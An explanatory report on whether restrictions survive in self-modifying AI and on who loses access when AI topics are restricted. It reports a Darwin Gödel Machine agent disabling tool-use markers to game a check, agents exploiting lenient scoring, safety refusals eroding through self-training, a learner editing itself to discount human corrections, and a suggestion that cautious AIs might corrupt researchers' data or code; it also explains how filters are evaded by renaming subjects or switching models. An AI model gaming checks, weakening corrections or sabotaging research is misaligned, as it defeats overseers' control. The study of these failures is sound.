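Salib expects learned goals to refer to the AI itself, because training rewards a system for what it does, not for what others do. An aversion to modelling Ana might therefore cover only the AI's own modelling, in which case the AI would not object to a successor that models her. Builders could instead aim for a preference that no system should model Ana, but this would give the AI a reason to interfere with other people's projects.

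Goal preservation also makes a lost restriction harder to restore. In a shorter version of the paper, Salib notes that a successor whose values had drifted would not want to return to its original values. If one generation loses the penalty for modelling Ana, the next generation protects a goal that doesn't include that penalty.

### What a proof would have to show

The strictest approach to self-modification requires a mathematical proof before every change. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, published in 2003, starts with a formal description of its hardware, its own code, its environment and its utility function. Part of the program searches for proofs, and the machine rewrites itself only after proving that making the change now yields more expected utility than keeping its code and searching further. It therefore does not accept a small improvement when it could expect more from waiting.

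A Gödel machine's proof requirement does not protect a restriction that is missing from its utility function. If the laboratory's AI were a Gödel machine and could prove that removing the filter gains 4 points per plan, it would remove the filter. To prevent this, the designers would have to put the restriction into the utility function, or accept only successors that provably keep it. Either way, the machine would need to reason about a statement such as "my successor will not analyse Ana".

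That statement needs an exact definition of analysing Ana, which nobody has. The designers could substitute a condition they can define, such as "my successor never opens the file of Ana's reviews". Proving this about ordinary program code may be feasible. But a planner that keeps a running score of features found in successful plans also meets the condition, because it never opens the file. Every successor would then have the same gap, despite a valid proof each time.

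A better definition would make the proof harder. The proof would have to cover whatever the successor might infer from the plans it sees accepted and, if the successor contains a neural network, what billions of weights compute. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can settle the question for every program, so the machine would have to reject every change it could not prove safe. It might then keep its restriction for as long as it ran but improve very little.

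Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed a further obstacle in 2013, which would remain even with a perfect definition. Suppose a system reasons in a formal theory T and wants to build a successor that takes an action only when T proves the action safe. To approve this successor without examining each of its future actions, the system must be able to prove in T that, for every action b,

(T proves that b is safe) → b is safe.

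Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a formal theory with enough arithmetic can prove the statement "if this theory proves that action b is safe, then b is safe" only if it can already prove that b is safe. A system that relies on such a theory to approve its successor would therefore have to check all the successor's possible actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor.

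One solution is to give the successor a weaker theory that the current system can prove sound. But each generation's theory is then weaker than its parent's. A system that starts 100 steps above the weakest usable theory can approve 100 generations, and the last one can approve none. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways to avoid this decline, each with drawbacks.

### Selection by score

Zhang and colleagues, who built the self-rewriting system Hyperagents, consider proof-based designs impractical in real-world settings. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes how the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 replaced the proof with testing. The system starts with one coding agent, which edits its own source code to produce new versions. Each version attempts a set of programming tasks, and working versions go into an archive from which the system picks parents for further changes. Its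 score on one programming benchmark rose from 14% to 31%.

Hyperagents uses a similar rule for picking parents. The chance that the system builds on version i is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is the version's score between 0 and 1, m is the average of the three best scores so far, and n is the number of working versions it has already produced. Good versions that have few descendants get the most attention.

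The formula gives a version less weight if a restriction lowers its score. Suppose a version with the restriction scores 0.5, an otherwise identical version without it scores 0.6, m is 0.6, and neither has descendants. Their weights are 0.27 and 0.50, so the system builds on the unrestricted version nearly twice as often, and that version's descendants also lack the restriction. If the restriction lowers the score by only 0.01, the weights are almost equal. But nothing in the rule favours keeping the restriction, so a version that loses it through an accidental edit is not penalised.

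The archive keeps the restricted version, so anyone can return to it. But if developers deploy the highest-scoring agent at the end, it will tend to be one without the restriction.

In one test of the Darwin Gödel Machine, selection rewarded a version that broke an explicit rule. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an attempt to reduce "tool use hallucination", in which an agent reports using a tool that it did not use. The check relied on markers that the agent's code logged whenever it used a tool, and the researchers told the agent not to change them. One version stopped logging the markers and scored highly, although the underlying fault remained. Another reached a good score without cheating, after its predecessors had improved the logging. The researchers hid the checking code from the agent, and this kind of cheating was more frequent when the code was visible.

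*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as a collapse of the distinction between the optimiser and what it optimises. If a guardrail is part of the structure that a system may redesign, the system treats it as another thing to improve.

Hyperagents makes more of the system editable than the Darwin Gödel Machine does. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure written by people examines an agent's failures and selects what it should improve. A sentence in that procedure such as "never remove the filter" would stay there, even if the agent sometimes ignored it. In Hyperagents, the part that selects what to change can itself be changed, and its starting instruction is to modify any part of the code, so the system could edit that sentence. Neither project included a restriction on analysing a subject, so nobody has measured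 how quickly selection would remove one.

### Measured erosion

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) measured a related property, the tendency to refuse harmful requests and avoid dangerous actions, in several self-improving systems before and after they changed themselves. One was SEAgent, which operates a computer and trains its own weights by practising the steps where its recent attempts went wrong. It was tested on RiOSWorld, which presents risks such as phishing websites and harmful instructions. After the self-training, SEAgent was clearly less safe in most of the test's risk categories. It carried out some harmful instructions that it had previously refused, and it no longer avoided phishing sites.

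SEAgent used a small model, with 7 billion parameters, and the comparison covers one benchmark at two points in time. The result is good evidence that self-training can erode safety, but a poor guide to how fast that would happen in a stronger model with better safety training.

Shao and colleagues followed another system more closely, testing it every 10 steps during 200 steps of training on programming problems that it invented for itself. Its safety declined gradually, even though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning can similarly undo a safeguard that developers added to a finished model.

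A system can also lose its caution while its weights stay the same. SE-Agent summarises lessons from past programming work and reads them before new tasks. Shao and colleagues ran it for three rounds on a model with 480 billion parameters. Its refusals of requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, while the share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, so many of the requests it no longer refused still did not produce working harmful code. The lessons came from ordinary software work, but the agent seems to have learned from them to attempt whatever it was asked to do.

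The loss can be sudden. In a customer service simulation, an agent with a memory behaved safely for about 50 rounds. It then gave a customer an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. A clean test at round 50 would not have warned an overseer of this.

Another system redesigned its own workflow to score better on programming tasks. Its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, even though the winning design, which generated three answers and combined them, looked harmless. Shao and colleagues traced the drop to the combining step, which favored detailed answers even when they were unsafe.

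The repairs recovered only part of the loss. Telling SE-Agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding a safety reminder to the combining step raised the refusal rate there from 5.6% to 13.1%. Extra safety training for one of the self-trained models raised its safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original score.

These results apply most directly to restrictions that consist of trained behaviour or instructions. A restriction made by filtering the training data would survive this kind of practice better, but a system with a memory like SE-Agent's could still collect the missing facts as it works.

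### Keeping the restriction out of reach

The usual remedy is to put whatever must not change where the system can't write to it. Zhang and colleagues kept the model and the scoring of Hyperagents fixed, partly for safety and partly to prevent cheating. They point out that every real system has some fixed boundary, even if it is only the hardware, and want to move this boundary outwards in future work.

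*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) builds a research agent around such a boundary. The agent may propose changes to its prompts, tools, skills and memory. A separate program that the agent can't edit, the kernel, holds the scoring code and budget. The kernel checks that a change touches only permitted files, and at most 12 of them. It then tests the new version on tasks the agent could see and tasks it couldn't, and rejects the change if either result gets noticeably worse or the cost rises by more than half. If the score jumps by more than 0.3, a person has to review the change, because such a large gain may mean the agent has found a way to cheat. The kernel keeps earlier versions so it can restore them.

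The laboratory could place its filter in such a kernel. But a filter can fail without anyone editing it, as the check on tool use did when the agent stopped writing the markers. If the filter searches the planner's notes for Ana's name, a new version of the planner that calls her "reviewer 2" gets past it. Ganesan's kernel partly avoids this weakness because it records the agent's tool calls itself rather than relying on the agent's account. A filter on analysis would need something comparable, such as a probe on the model's activations. The laboratory would then have to freeze the model or retest the probe after each change to the weights.

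A boundary around code also has to cover which model the code uses. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own software, and warns that such an agent may select a different model. If the restriction consists of unlearning in one model's weights, an agent with access to another company's model can escape it by changing one line of code to send its questions there.

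The system protects the files that govern the agent, and reviewers must approve each change before it takes effect. The agent cannot control the spending limit or the emergency stop. The level of protection depends on the mode the owner picks. One mode blocks all edits to the agent's own code, another protects only the governing files, and a third allows edits to those files too if reviewers approve. An owner who wants faster progress can therefore choose weaker protection.

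Parts the system cannot edit improve only when people improve them. Ganesan reports that changes the operator made by hand were decisive for several results, and that some of these changes were to parts the agent could not edit. Zhang and colleagues also accept that fixing the selection and evaluation rules limits how far their system can improve itself. People must therefore keep updating a filter on analysis as the system becomes more capable. If they let the system update the filter, it could again change its own restriction.

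There is little evidence yet about how well such a gate works over many changes. Ganesan's agent submitted one set of working notes it had written for itself to the gate, and the kernel rejected them because of their cost. On the research tasks, the agents exploited lenient scoring rules four times, usually within one round.

### How small losses add up

Self-improving systems make many changes, so even a small risk of losing a restriction at each change adds up. If each accepted change preserves the restriction with probability q, and the changes are independent, the restriction survives n changes with probability qⁿ. With q = 0.99, this probability falls just below 50% after 69 changes, to 37% after 100, and to 5% after 300.

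The true value of q could be much lower. If SE-Agent lost its refusals evenly over its three rounds, it kept only about 82% of them in each round. For a restriction the system never has reason to modify, q could also be higher.

Independence is a strong assumption, and restrictions may last longer or less long than it predicts. Some may be so well built that no ordinary change affects them, and others so fragile that the first change breaks them. If 99 in 100 are sturdy, the average risk at the first change is still 1%, but 99% of them survive 300 changes. Selection, however, can make a restriction more likely to be lost. A system that keeps an archive and produces 80 new versions, each with a 1% chance of losing the restriction, has a 55% chance of producing at least one without it. If that version scores better, the system will favour it.

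Checking each change and rolling back any that remove the restriction makes it much more likely to survive. If a check detects the loss with probability d, the chance of an undetected loss at each change falls to (1 − q)(1 − d). With q = 0.99 and d = 0.9, the restriction survives 100 changes with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90%, and 300 changes with probability 74%. With d = 0.99, it survives 300 changes with probability 97%.

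A high d is hard to reach because a restriction may fail only in rare situations. If a changed system breaks the restriction in one situation in 1,000, 100 random tests will miss this about 90% of the time. A 95% chance of catching it takes about 3,000 tests.

Repeating the check helps if its misses are random, because the next check will probably catch a loss that an earlier one missed, and the overseers can then restore the last good version. But repetition won't catch a kind of loss that the check always misses. In one of Ganesan's fully automatic runs, an agent wrote a score that pointed in the wrong direction. The run's tests on known cases, an agent that tried to find exploits, and an independent check of the result all missed the error.

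A restriction can also weaken gradually if the check on it tolerates small losses. Ganesan's kernel allows results to fall by up to 0.03, because scores vary from run to run. If a laboratory used the same tolerance for a restriction and compared each version only with its predecessor, 20 changes could each lose 0.02 and still pass the check, for a total loss of 0.4. Comparing every version with the original would prevent this, but the laboratory would have to keep the original and its test results.

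Rolling back restores the system's files but does not undo everything the system did in the meantime. If an unrestricted version spent a day working out what Ana likes and wrote it in a shared notebook, the restored version can read the notebook. Overseers would also have to restore the notebook and trace anything the unrestricted version sent elsewhere and any successor it started.

### When the forbidden topic is the system itself

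Banning a self-modifying AI from analysing its own design should help its other restrictions last longer, because a system that can't understand itself can't make informed changes to its design. How much the ban achieves depends on what the system has to analyse in order to improve.

Today's systems analyse themselves a good deal. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* presents ELITE, an agent that never tests its new versions on tasks while improving. It reads its own source code, identifies specific weaknesses, and writes a separate program to fix each one. It then compares these programs and rewrites the compatible fixes into a single new version. On 60 difficult programming tasks, its score rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% but took about nine times as long. ELITE did rely on automatic checks that each new program ran properly, and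 its performance collapsed without them. An effective ban on self-analysis would stop this method from working.

Restricting analysis would also hamper the Darwin Gödel Machine. Before each change, a model reads the agent's code and a record of a task the agent attempted, then proposes one general improvement.

A system can improve without understanding itself. Natural selection improved organisms for billions of years although none of them understood how they worked. A program could similarly make random edits to its own code and keep those that raise its score. Salib considers this less reliable than directed research. It is also expensive, because most random edits break a program and each version must be tested on every task. Testing 80 versions on 60 tasks takes 4,800 runs. Falling costs make this kind of search more affordable.

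A ban on self-analysis therefore slows improvement, but the improvement that remains is the kind people find hardest to oversee. ELITE records which weakness each change should fix, so reviewers can compare that reason with the code. A random edit that raised the score has no such explanation. It might have worked by weakening a filter, and the system could not detect this.

A ban on self-analysis is also unusually hard to define for a programming agent, because the agent works on software and its scaffold is software. If it may repair other programming agents, it knows how to repair itself. Enforcing the ban would require recognising the agent's own code even after someone has renamed the files, and deciding whether a copy of the agent counts as the agent itself. Two agents that may each analyse the other, but not themselves, could improve each other without breaking the rule.

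The drawback of a successful ban is clearest in systems that find their own faults. Razzhigaev and colleagues report on Hope, a copy of their agent that had been running for 161 days by August 2026. People noticed that it sometimes sent the same message twice. Hope traced the fault to a duplicate step in its code and added a guard against it. It also found that its reviews of its own code were failing because it was loading more text than the model could read, although the error had made the model appear unavailable. Under a ban on self-analysis, engineers would have had to diagnose both faults. That might be acceptable for a laboratory with one system, but less so for a company that runs thousands.

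The memory that Hyperagents developed contains a similar example. One version of the system, which predicted whether conferences would accept research papers, began predicting acceptance for 94% of them, and its accuracy fell to 52%. Its notes recorded that the previous change had overcorrected, and proposed clear criteria for rejection. A system that could not examine its own record would not have identified the cause.

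A system that lacks certain concepts may also be unable to learn from corrections that use them. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that a safe self-modifying system must stay "teachable", meaning that people's corrections can still change its behaviour in general ways. A system that removes internal features because they don't help its score may lose what it needs to represent deception or consent. If it does, correcting it for deceiving someone can teach it only to avoid that particular case.

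Their argument applies to deliberate exclusions as well as accidental ones. If the laboratory keeps its AI from representing people, the AI can learn from a complaint that a plan misled Ana only that it should not submit that plan. If the AI can't represent itself, it can't use the information that it tends to skip safety checks when a deadline is near. Developers could still retrain it on many examples, but they would need one for each kind of mistake.

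A self-modifying system can also stop learning from corrections while appearing to improve. Wang and colleagues describe a learner that receives both task rewards and human corrections, and edits itself so that corrections count for less. If each edit reduced their weight by 10%, the weight would fall to about 12% of its original value after 20 edits. The system would still pass ordinary tests but respond much less to the same correction. They recommend testing how much a fixed batch of corrections changes the system after each self-edit, and reserving some of its capacity for future corrections. Their evidence is theoretical, apart from a small artificial experiment.

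### An AI that fears its successor

Salib argues that an AI might not modify itself even when it could, because the reasons people have to fear a more capable AI also apply to an AI considering building one. The successor may have different goals, compete for the same resources, and be able to destroy its creator. This challenges the usual view that an AI with goals will want to improve itself because a more capable AI is better at achieving any goal.

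He illustrates this with an AI that people trained to make paper clips. Because it was rewarded for bending metal into clips, it came to value bending. It trains a more capable successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor is an improvement by the measure of the reward, but by the first AI's values it is a failure that will use up the metal. The first AI can copy the reward but not its own learned goal, which is spread over billions of parameters that nobody knows how to read.

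Salib concludes that what an AI does depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising this risk, improving itself, and aligning a successor with its own goals. He expects them to arrive in that order, because most people can understand the risk, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time when AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

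The paper dates from May 2024, when the best public models were poor at AI research. Systems that improve themselves are now common, and no agent in the experiments described above was reported to have refused because it feared its successor. Hope kept choosing its own improvements for months. This is only weak evidence against Salib, because these agents mostly edited their scaffolds and kept the same kind of model underneath, and their developers had told them to improve. His argument concerns AI systems with firm goals of their own, for which a new model is a potential rival. He also accepts that people might use AI that isn't aware of its own goals to improve AI, and he considers this a serious danger.

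If Salib is right, an AI that is too cautious to modify itself would also leave its restrictions in place for as long as that caution lasted. Its caution would not stop people from building the next system. Salib suggests that cautious AIs might try to prevent that too, by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code, which developers could not count as a safety feature.

Salib's argument also counts against a ban on self-analysis. To recognise the risk, an AI has to know that it has goals and that a successor might have different ones. To build a successor safely, it has to find out what its own goals are. A successful ban would prevent both but still allow improvement by blind search. The AI could then improve itself without recognising the danger, which is what Salib expects to make it stop.

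## Who loses and who keeps access when AI topics are restricted

A restriction that works also denies some people analysis they could have used. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, and comparing them shows who lost access and who kept it.

Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but its filter passed requests on several subjects to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had the same weights but fewer restrictions, and went first to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), the programme had just grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200.

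### What people lost and what came back

Ordinary users mainly lost help with biology and chemistry, including schoolwork and questions about symptoms. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered instead and users saw a notice. Software that used the model through Anthropic's API got a refusal unless its developer had set up a fallback, according to Anthropic's system card. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe': Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* reported that some harmless sessions stopped mid-task. Business customers also lost some privacy, because Anthropic began keeping their traffic with these models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

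Biologists lost more. Gene therapies often use a modified virus to carry a gene into a patient's cells. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos-class models were better than specialised protein models at predicting how changes to such a virus would affect its outer shell, despite having no training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, so Anthropic blocked most biology and chemistry in Fable 5.

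Security researchers could not use Fable 5 to look for software flaws, write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), or break into a client's network with the client's permission.

| Group | Lost at launch | Restored later | Still restricted on the public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Most biology and chemistry answers | Most health and educational questions (August) | Harmless questions that the filter misjudges |
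| Biologists | Nearly all professional work | Some clinical work (August) | Virology, toxicology and molecular design |
| Security researchers | Finding flaws, writing exploits, testing networks | Finding flaws in source code (September) | Writing exploits, testing networks, searching compiled programs |

The August change helped patients and students much more than scientists. Later that month, in *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic offered research laboratories a new subscription plan but still limited biologists and chemists to the Opus models. Fable 5.2, released in November, interrupts people much less often than its predecessors, but Help Net Security reports that it still blocks most biology research.

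### Verification programmes

People whose work falls under the restrictions can apply to have some of them lifted. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program first gave vetted security teams Opus and Sonnet models with weaker cybersecurity safeguards. By November it also covered Mythos 5.2. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, gives vetted scientists Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research, while the other restrictions stay in place. It enrolled its first participants in late August. In September only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes both programmes as recently expanded.

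OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* similarly offers a less restricted version of its services to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI reviews each institution's governance and its biosafety and security controls, and it concedes that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. For cybersecurity, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that OpenAI gives unrestricted access only to vetted researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

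Both companies restrict who may ask and leave the model's knowledge as it is. This can reduce misuse even if the vetting is poor at spotting bad intentions, because fewer people have access. Suppose 10 million people use a model and one in 10,000 would misuse it. Opening every subject to everyone gives 1,000 such people access. Opening it to 20,000 vetted people gives about two of them access, even if the vetting catches nobody. But a verified user with bad intentions gets everything the programme offers, and so does anyone who steals a verified account.

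### The hidden limit on AI development

Page 13 of Anthropic's 319-page system card for Fable 5 stated that the model would give weaker help with frontier AI development, without telling the user. The limit covered work such as building the systems that train large language models or designing the chips they run on.

Mowshowitz quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic could change the user's prompt, steer the model's activations, or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small addition to a network and leaves most of its weights unchanged. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

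If someone trying to repair a fault in a training system is told that a weaker model has answered, they can check the answer more carefully or ask elsewhere. If the answer is deliberately weaker but looks normal, they may spend days following it. Because nobody can tell which answers Anthropic has weakened, people also have reason to doubt the other 999,700 in each million.

Critics objected within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected several of their responses in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the loss of access "appalling" and the policy anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that talk of AI safety is a cover for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, objected that the limit would also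 affect people using AI to work on cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Other critics, according to Understanding AI, worried that academics could no longer measure the model's abilities properly.

Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the release. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and replaced the hidden limit with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8, as it does for biology and cybersecurity. The revised system card of 11 June lists the change. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restriction altogether (*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, 2026).

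The reversal settled how users would find out about the restriction, but people still disagree about its purpose. Anthropic presented it as a safety measure to avoid speeding up AI development, and especially to avoid helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards. The company had described this risk in a February report, four months before the launch, so it did not invent the reason to answer its critics. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but that ban would not stop developers willing to break it.

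Commercial interest would also explain these facts, since a company that sells the most capable model benefits from keeping rivals from using it to catch up. The system card's table of contents lists the original measures as "competitive use safeguards". Neither verification programme covers AI development, so a university researcher who wants to study how large models train has no route to access like the one open to a virologist.

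Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, made the strongest objection to the safety explanation. He argued that Anthropic, then the leading laboratory, could still use its best model for frontier research while limiting everyone else, so the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. Later evidence supports part of this. Mowshowitz reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated in November that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. A restriction that doesn't cover Anthropic's own research can't do much to prevent AI from speeding up its own development. It could still slow a reckless competitor, which is a narrower aim and the one Anthropic stated most clearly.

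Safety and market protection probably both played a part. If a rival had safeguards as good as Anthropic's, safety would be a much weaker reason to refuse it help, but the commercial reason would be as strong as before.

### Benefits forgone

Protein design gives some idea of what scientists outside the programmes miss. Many medicines work by binding to a protein in the body, so finding a molecule that binds well is an early step towards a drug. Anthropic had outside organisations test Mythos 5.1's designs against 12 targets, and nearly half of the designs bound, compared with the usual 10–15%. At those rates, a scientist who needs five working binders would have to test about 10 designs instead of 33 to 50.

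These figures overstate the loss, because researchers without Mythos can still use the Opus models. On a related protein-design test reported in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6%. But Anthropic ran Opus without its safeguards, so the gap may be wider for the public version. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes results that came from Mythos and Opus together, when the most capable public model blocked this kind of research.

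The argument for accepting the loss is that the same abilities also help people who want to cause harm. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic paired six biologists with AI experts and gave each pair 16 hours to design a way to protect crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Three pairs included a specialist in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist beat all three that had one, on both scientific quality and feasibility. Six pairs are too few to measure the effect precisely, but the result suggests that the model can partly replace rare expertise. That would help both a small hospital laboratory and a group trying to make a weapon without a specialist.

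Whether the restriction is worth it depends on how the harm it prevents compares with the benefits it removes. Let Δp be the amount by which the restriction lowers the yearly chance of an attack, L the number of people such an attack would kill, and B the number of lives that the blocked research would save each year. Counting only lives, the restriction does more good than harm if

Δp · L > B.

If an attack would kill a million people and the restriction lowers its yearly chance by one in 10,000, the restriction saves 100 lives a year on average. If it also blocks research that would have saved 200 lives a year, it does more harm than good. But if a verification programme lets 80% of that research go ahead, the loss falls to 40 lives a year and the restriction is worthwhile, provided that the programme doesn't let attackers in.

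Nobody knows Δp to within a factor of ten, so informed people can look at the same evidence and disagree. The calculation is more useful for comparing designs. A narrower filter or a faster verification programme reduces B and may not raise the risk much.

A broad ban on toxicology could block research like the work that led to captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Anthropic points out that scientists developed it by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure collapse. A drug company's request to identify those components would look much like a poisoner's.

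### Unequal access to knowledge

Some organisations can now find flaws in their software that others will miss. According to Anthropic, one security firm found that every other frontier model it had tried missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's discovery results. A small software company without Mythos must either find such bugs another way or leave them for someone else to find. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* concluded that the gap between haves and have-nots in cybersecurity had widened, citing both the price and the approval process.

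Chris Boehm, an executive at the security company Zero Networks, argued at the launch of Fable 5 that a capability limited to 200 organisations "barely moves the needle" for the industry. He thought defenders could match attackers' speed only if everyone could examine their own code. This is a good argument for general access to bug-finding, which Anthropic allowed three months later. It is a weaker argument for general access to exploit-writing, because defenders can often fix a flaw without a working exploit, while attackers need one.

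Limited early access can also benefit people who don't have it. If Mozilla uses early access to Mythos to repair a flaw before anyone can exploit it, every Firefox user is safer. This works best for widely used software, and less well for a hospital's custom booking system that only the hospital can inspect.

Anthropic also offers limited access through Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs. Business customers can use it without joining the verification programme, but they cannot ask the model anything they like. A similar service could check a biologist's experimental plan for errors without answering open-ended questions about viruses. It would have to recognise dangerous plans, though, so the problem of telling good uses from bad ones would remain.

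### An advantage for systems without the restriction

When one developer restricts a subject, users can go to another. After Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify a set of software flaws in June, Anthropic tested whether other models could find them. Anthropic reported that several less capable models could, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Blocking Fable 5 therefore kept little from attackers in this case.

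Anthropic had a reason to publish this comparison, since it wanted the government to see the incident as minor. The comparison also covers only routine tasks, and restrictions matter more where a model can do something its rivals can't. Anthropic says the researchers' technique exposed none of Mythos's most advanced abilities.

The lead held by those who keep access may not last long. In Anthropic's test of rediscovering published software flaws, Mythos 5.1 found 78.3%. By November, Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off, so a capability that only the restricted class of model had in September reached a cheaper class within two months. Other companies can also copy abilities through distillation, and Anthropic says it has detected large-scale attempts to do this on behalf of developers in authoritarian countries. A restriction may therefore delay others by only months, which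 is still useful if defenders use that time to repair software.

Fable 5's dangerous knowledge remains in its weights, and Anthropic acknowledges in its system card that a sophisticated state that made a determined effort would have a significant chance of getting at it, for instance by stealing the weights. The filter would still limit a graduate student, but not a state that had the weights. Removing the subject from the training data would protect better against theft, but the vetted scientists who use Mythos would also lose that knowledge.

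The advantage is smaller if the leading developers adopt similar restrictions, as Anthropic and OpenAI have partly done. Anthropic wants governments to put such rules into law and apply them equally. Users could then no longer avoid the restrictions by switching between law-abiding companies, but the law would not reach a foreign developer that releases its models' weights.

### Answers distorted outside the forbidden topic

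Restrictions can also affect subjects that nobody meant to restrict. One way to measure this is to compare Fable with Mythos on general tests, since the two differ only in their safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. On a test of scientific computing in November, the gap between the 5.2 versions was only 0.7 percentage points. Some of the tasks may involve security or biology, so part of the gap may be intended.

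The effect can be much larger on a particular test. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reported that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the first version. On the programming benchmark ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. Testers who missed the fallback would have credited Fable with Opus 4.8's abilities.

These distortions come from a filter that hands a whole request to another model. People can see them, and a better filter can remove them. When developers train a restriction into the model itself, the side effects can be harder to notice. The best-known evidence comes from political censorship in Chinese models.

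In 2026, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu published a comparison of Chinese and Western models on 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more factual errors. These distortions were within the censored subject, and the errors matter because a reader is less likely to notice a wrong answer than a refusal.

In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike tested whether restrictions on political topics also affect a model's work on other subjects. It asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, to write ordinary computer programs, and added politically sensitive details to some of the requests. Without such details, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws. When the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%, although the location has no bearing on how to write secure code. When the customer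 was Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, the model refused 45% of the time, often after planning the full program in its written reasoning.

CrowdStrike did not claim that anyone had planned this. It suggested that training the model to follow the official line had given it negative associations with certain words, which then affected unrelated work. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation directly. R1 dates from January 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

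Another experiment suggests that a model's censorship can be removed without much effect on its other abilities. In February 2025 the AI company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions it had avoided, and reported that the model's performance in mathematics and reasoning stayed about the same. This fits the evidence that fine-tuning often changes a model's behaviour while leaving most of its knowledge intact. But Perplexity did not test for the kind of effect that CrowdStrike found, which appears only when an ordinary task mentions a sensitive subject.

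Anthropic's hidden limit on AI development would have acted partly inside the model, through steering and fine-tuning. Anthropic expected it to have minimal effect on anything else, but outsiders would have struggled to check this because they could not tell when the limit was active. Making the limit visible was therefore useful for testing it as well as for keeping users' trust.

### Who should draw the line

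At present the developer usually decides what to restrict. It knows the model best and can change the filter quickly, but it has its own interests. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that Anthropic built a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area for physical experiments. The company has said it intends to run drug programmes in areas that pharmaceutical firms find unprofitable, although a spokesperson said the laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery. A company that develops drugs while deciding which other drug developers may use its best model has a conflict of interest, even if it makes every decision in good faith.

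Outside assessors could reduce this problem. *Review of the CB risk determination* examines Anthropic's judgement about the chemical and biological risks of Mythos 5.1. The review notes that Anthropic gave outside groups a near-final model to assess other risks, such as dangerous behaviour by the model itself, but disclosed no comparable independent assessment of chemical and biological risks. Because the evidence on those risks is largely subjective, the review recommends that a third party see the private data and publish its own conclusions. An assessor might find the restrictions too loose, but could also find them too strict, which would help the biologists who are locked out.

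Governments have the authority to weigh public risks, but their restrictions can affect people they don't target. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the US government learned of the Amazon report and placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government let some US organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day with a stricter filter.

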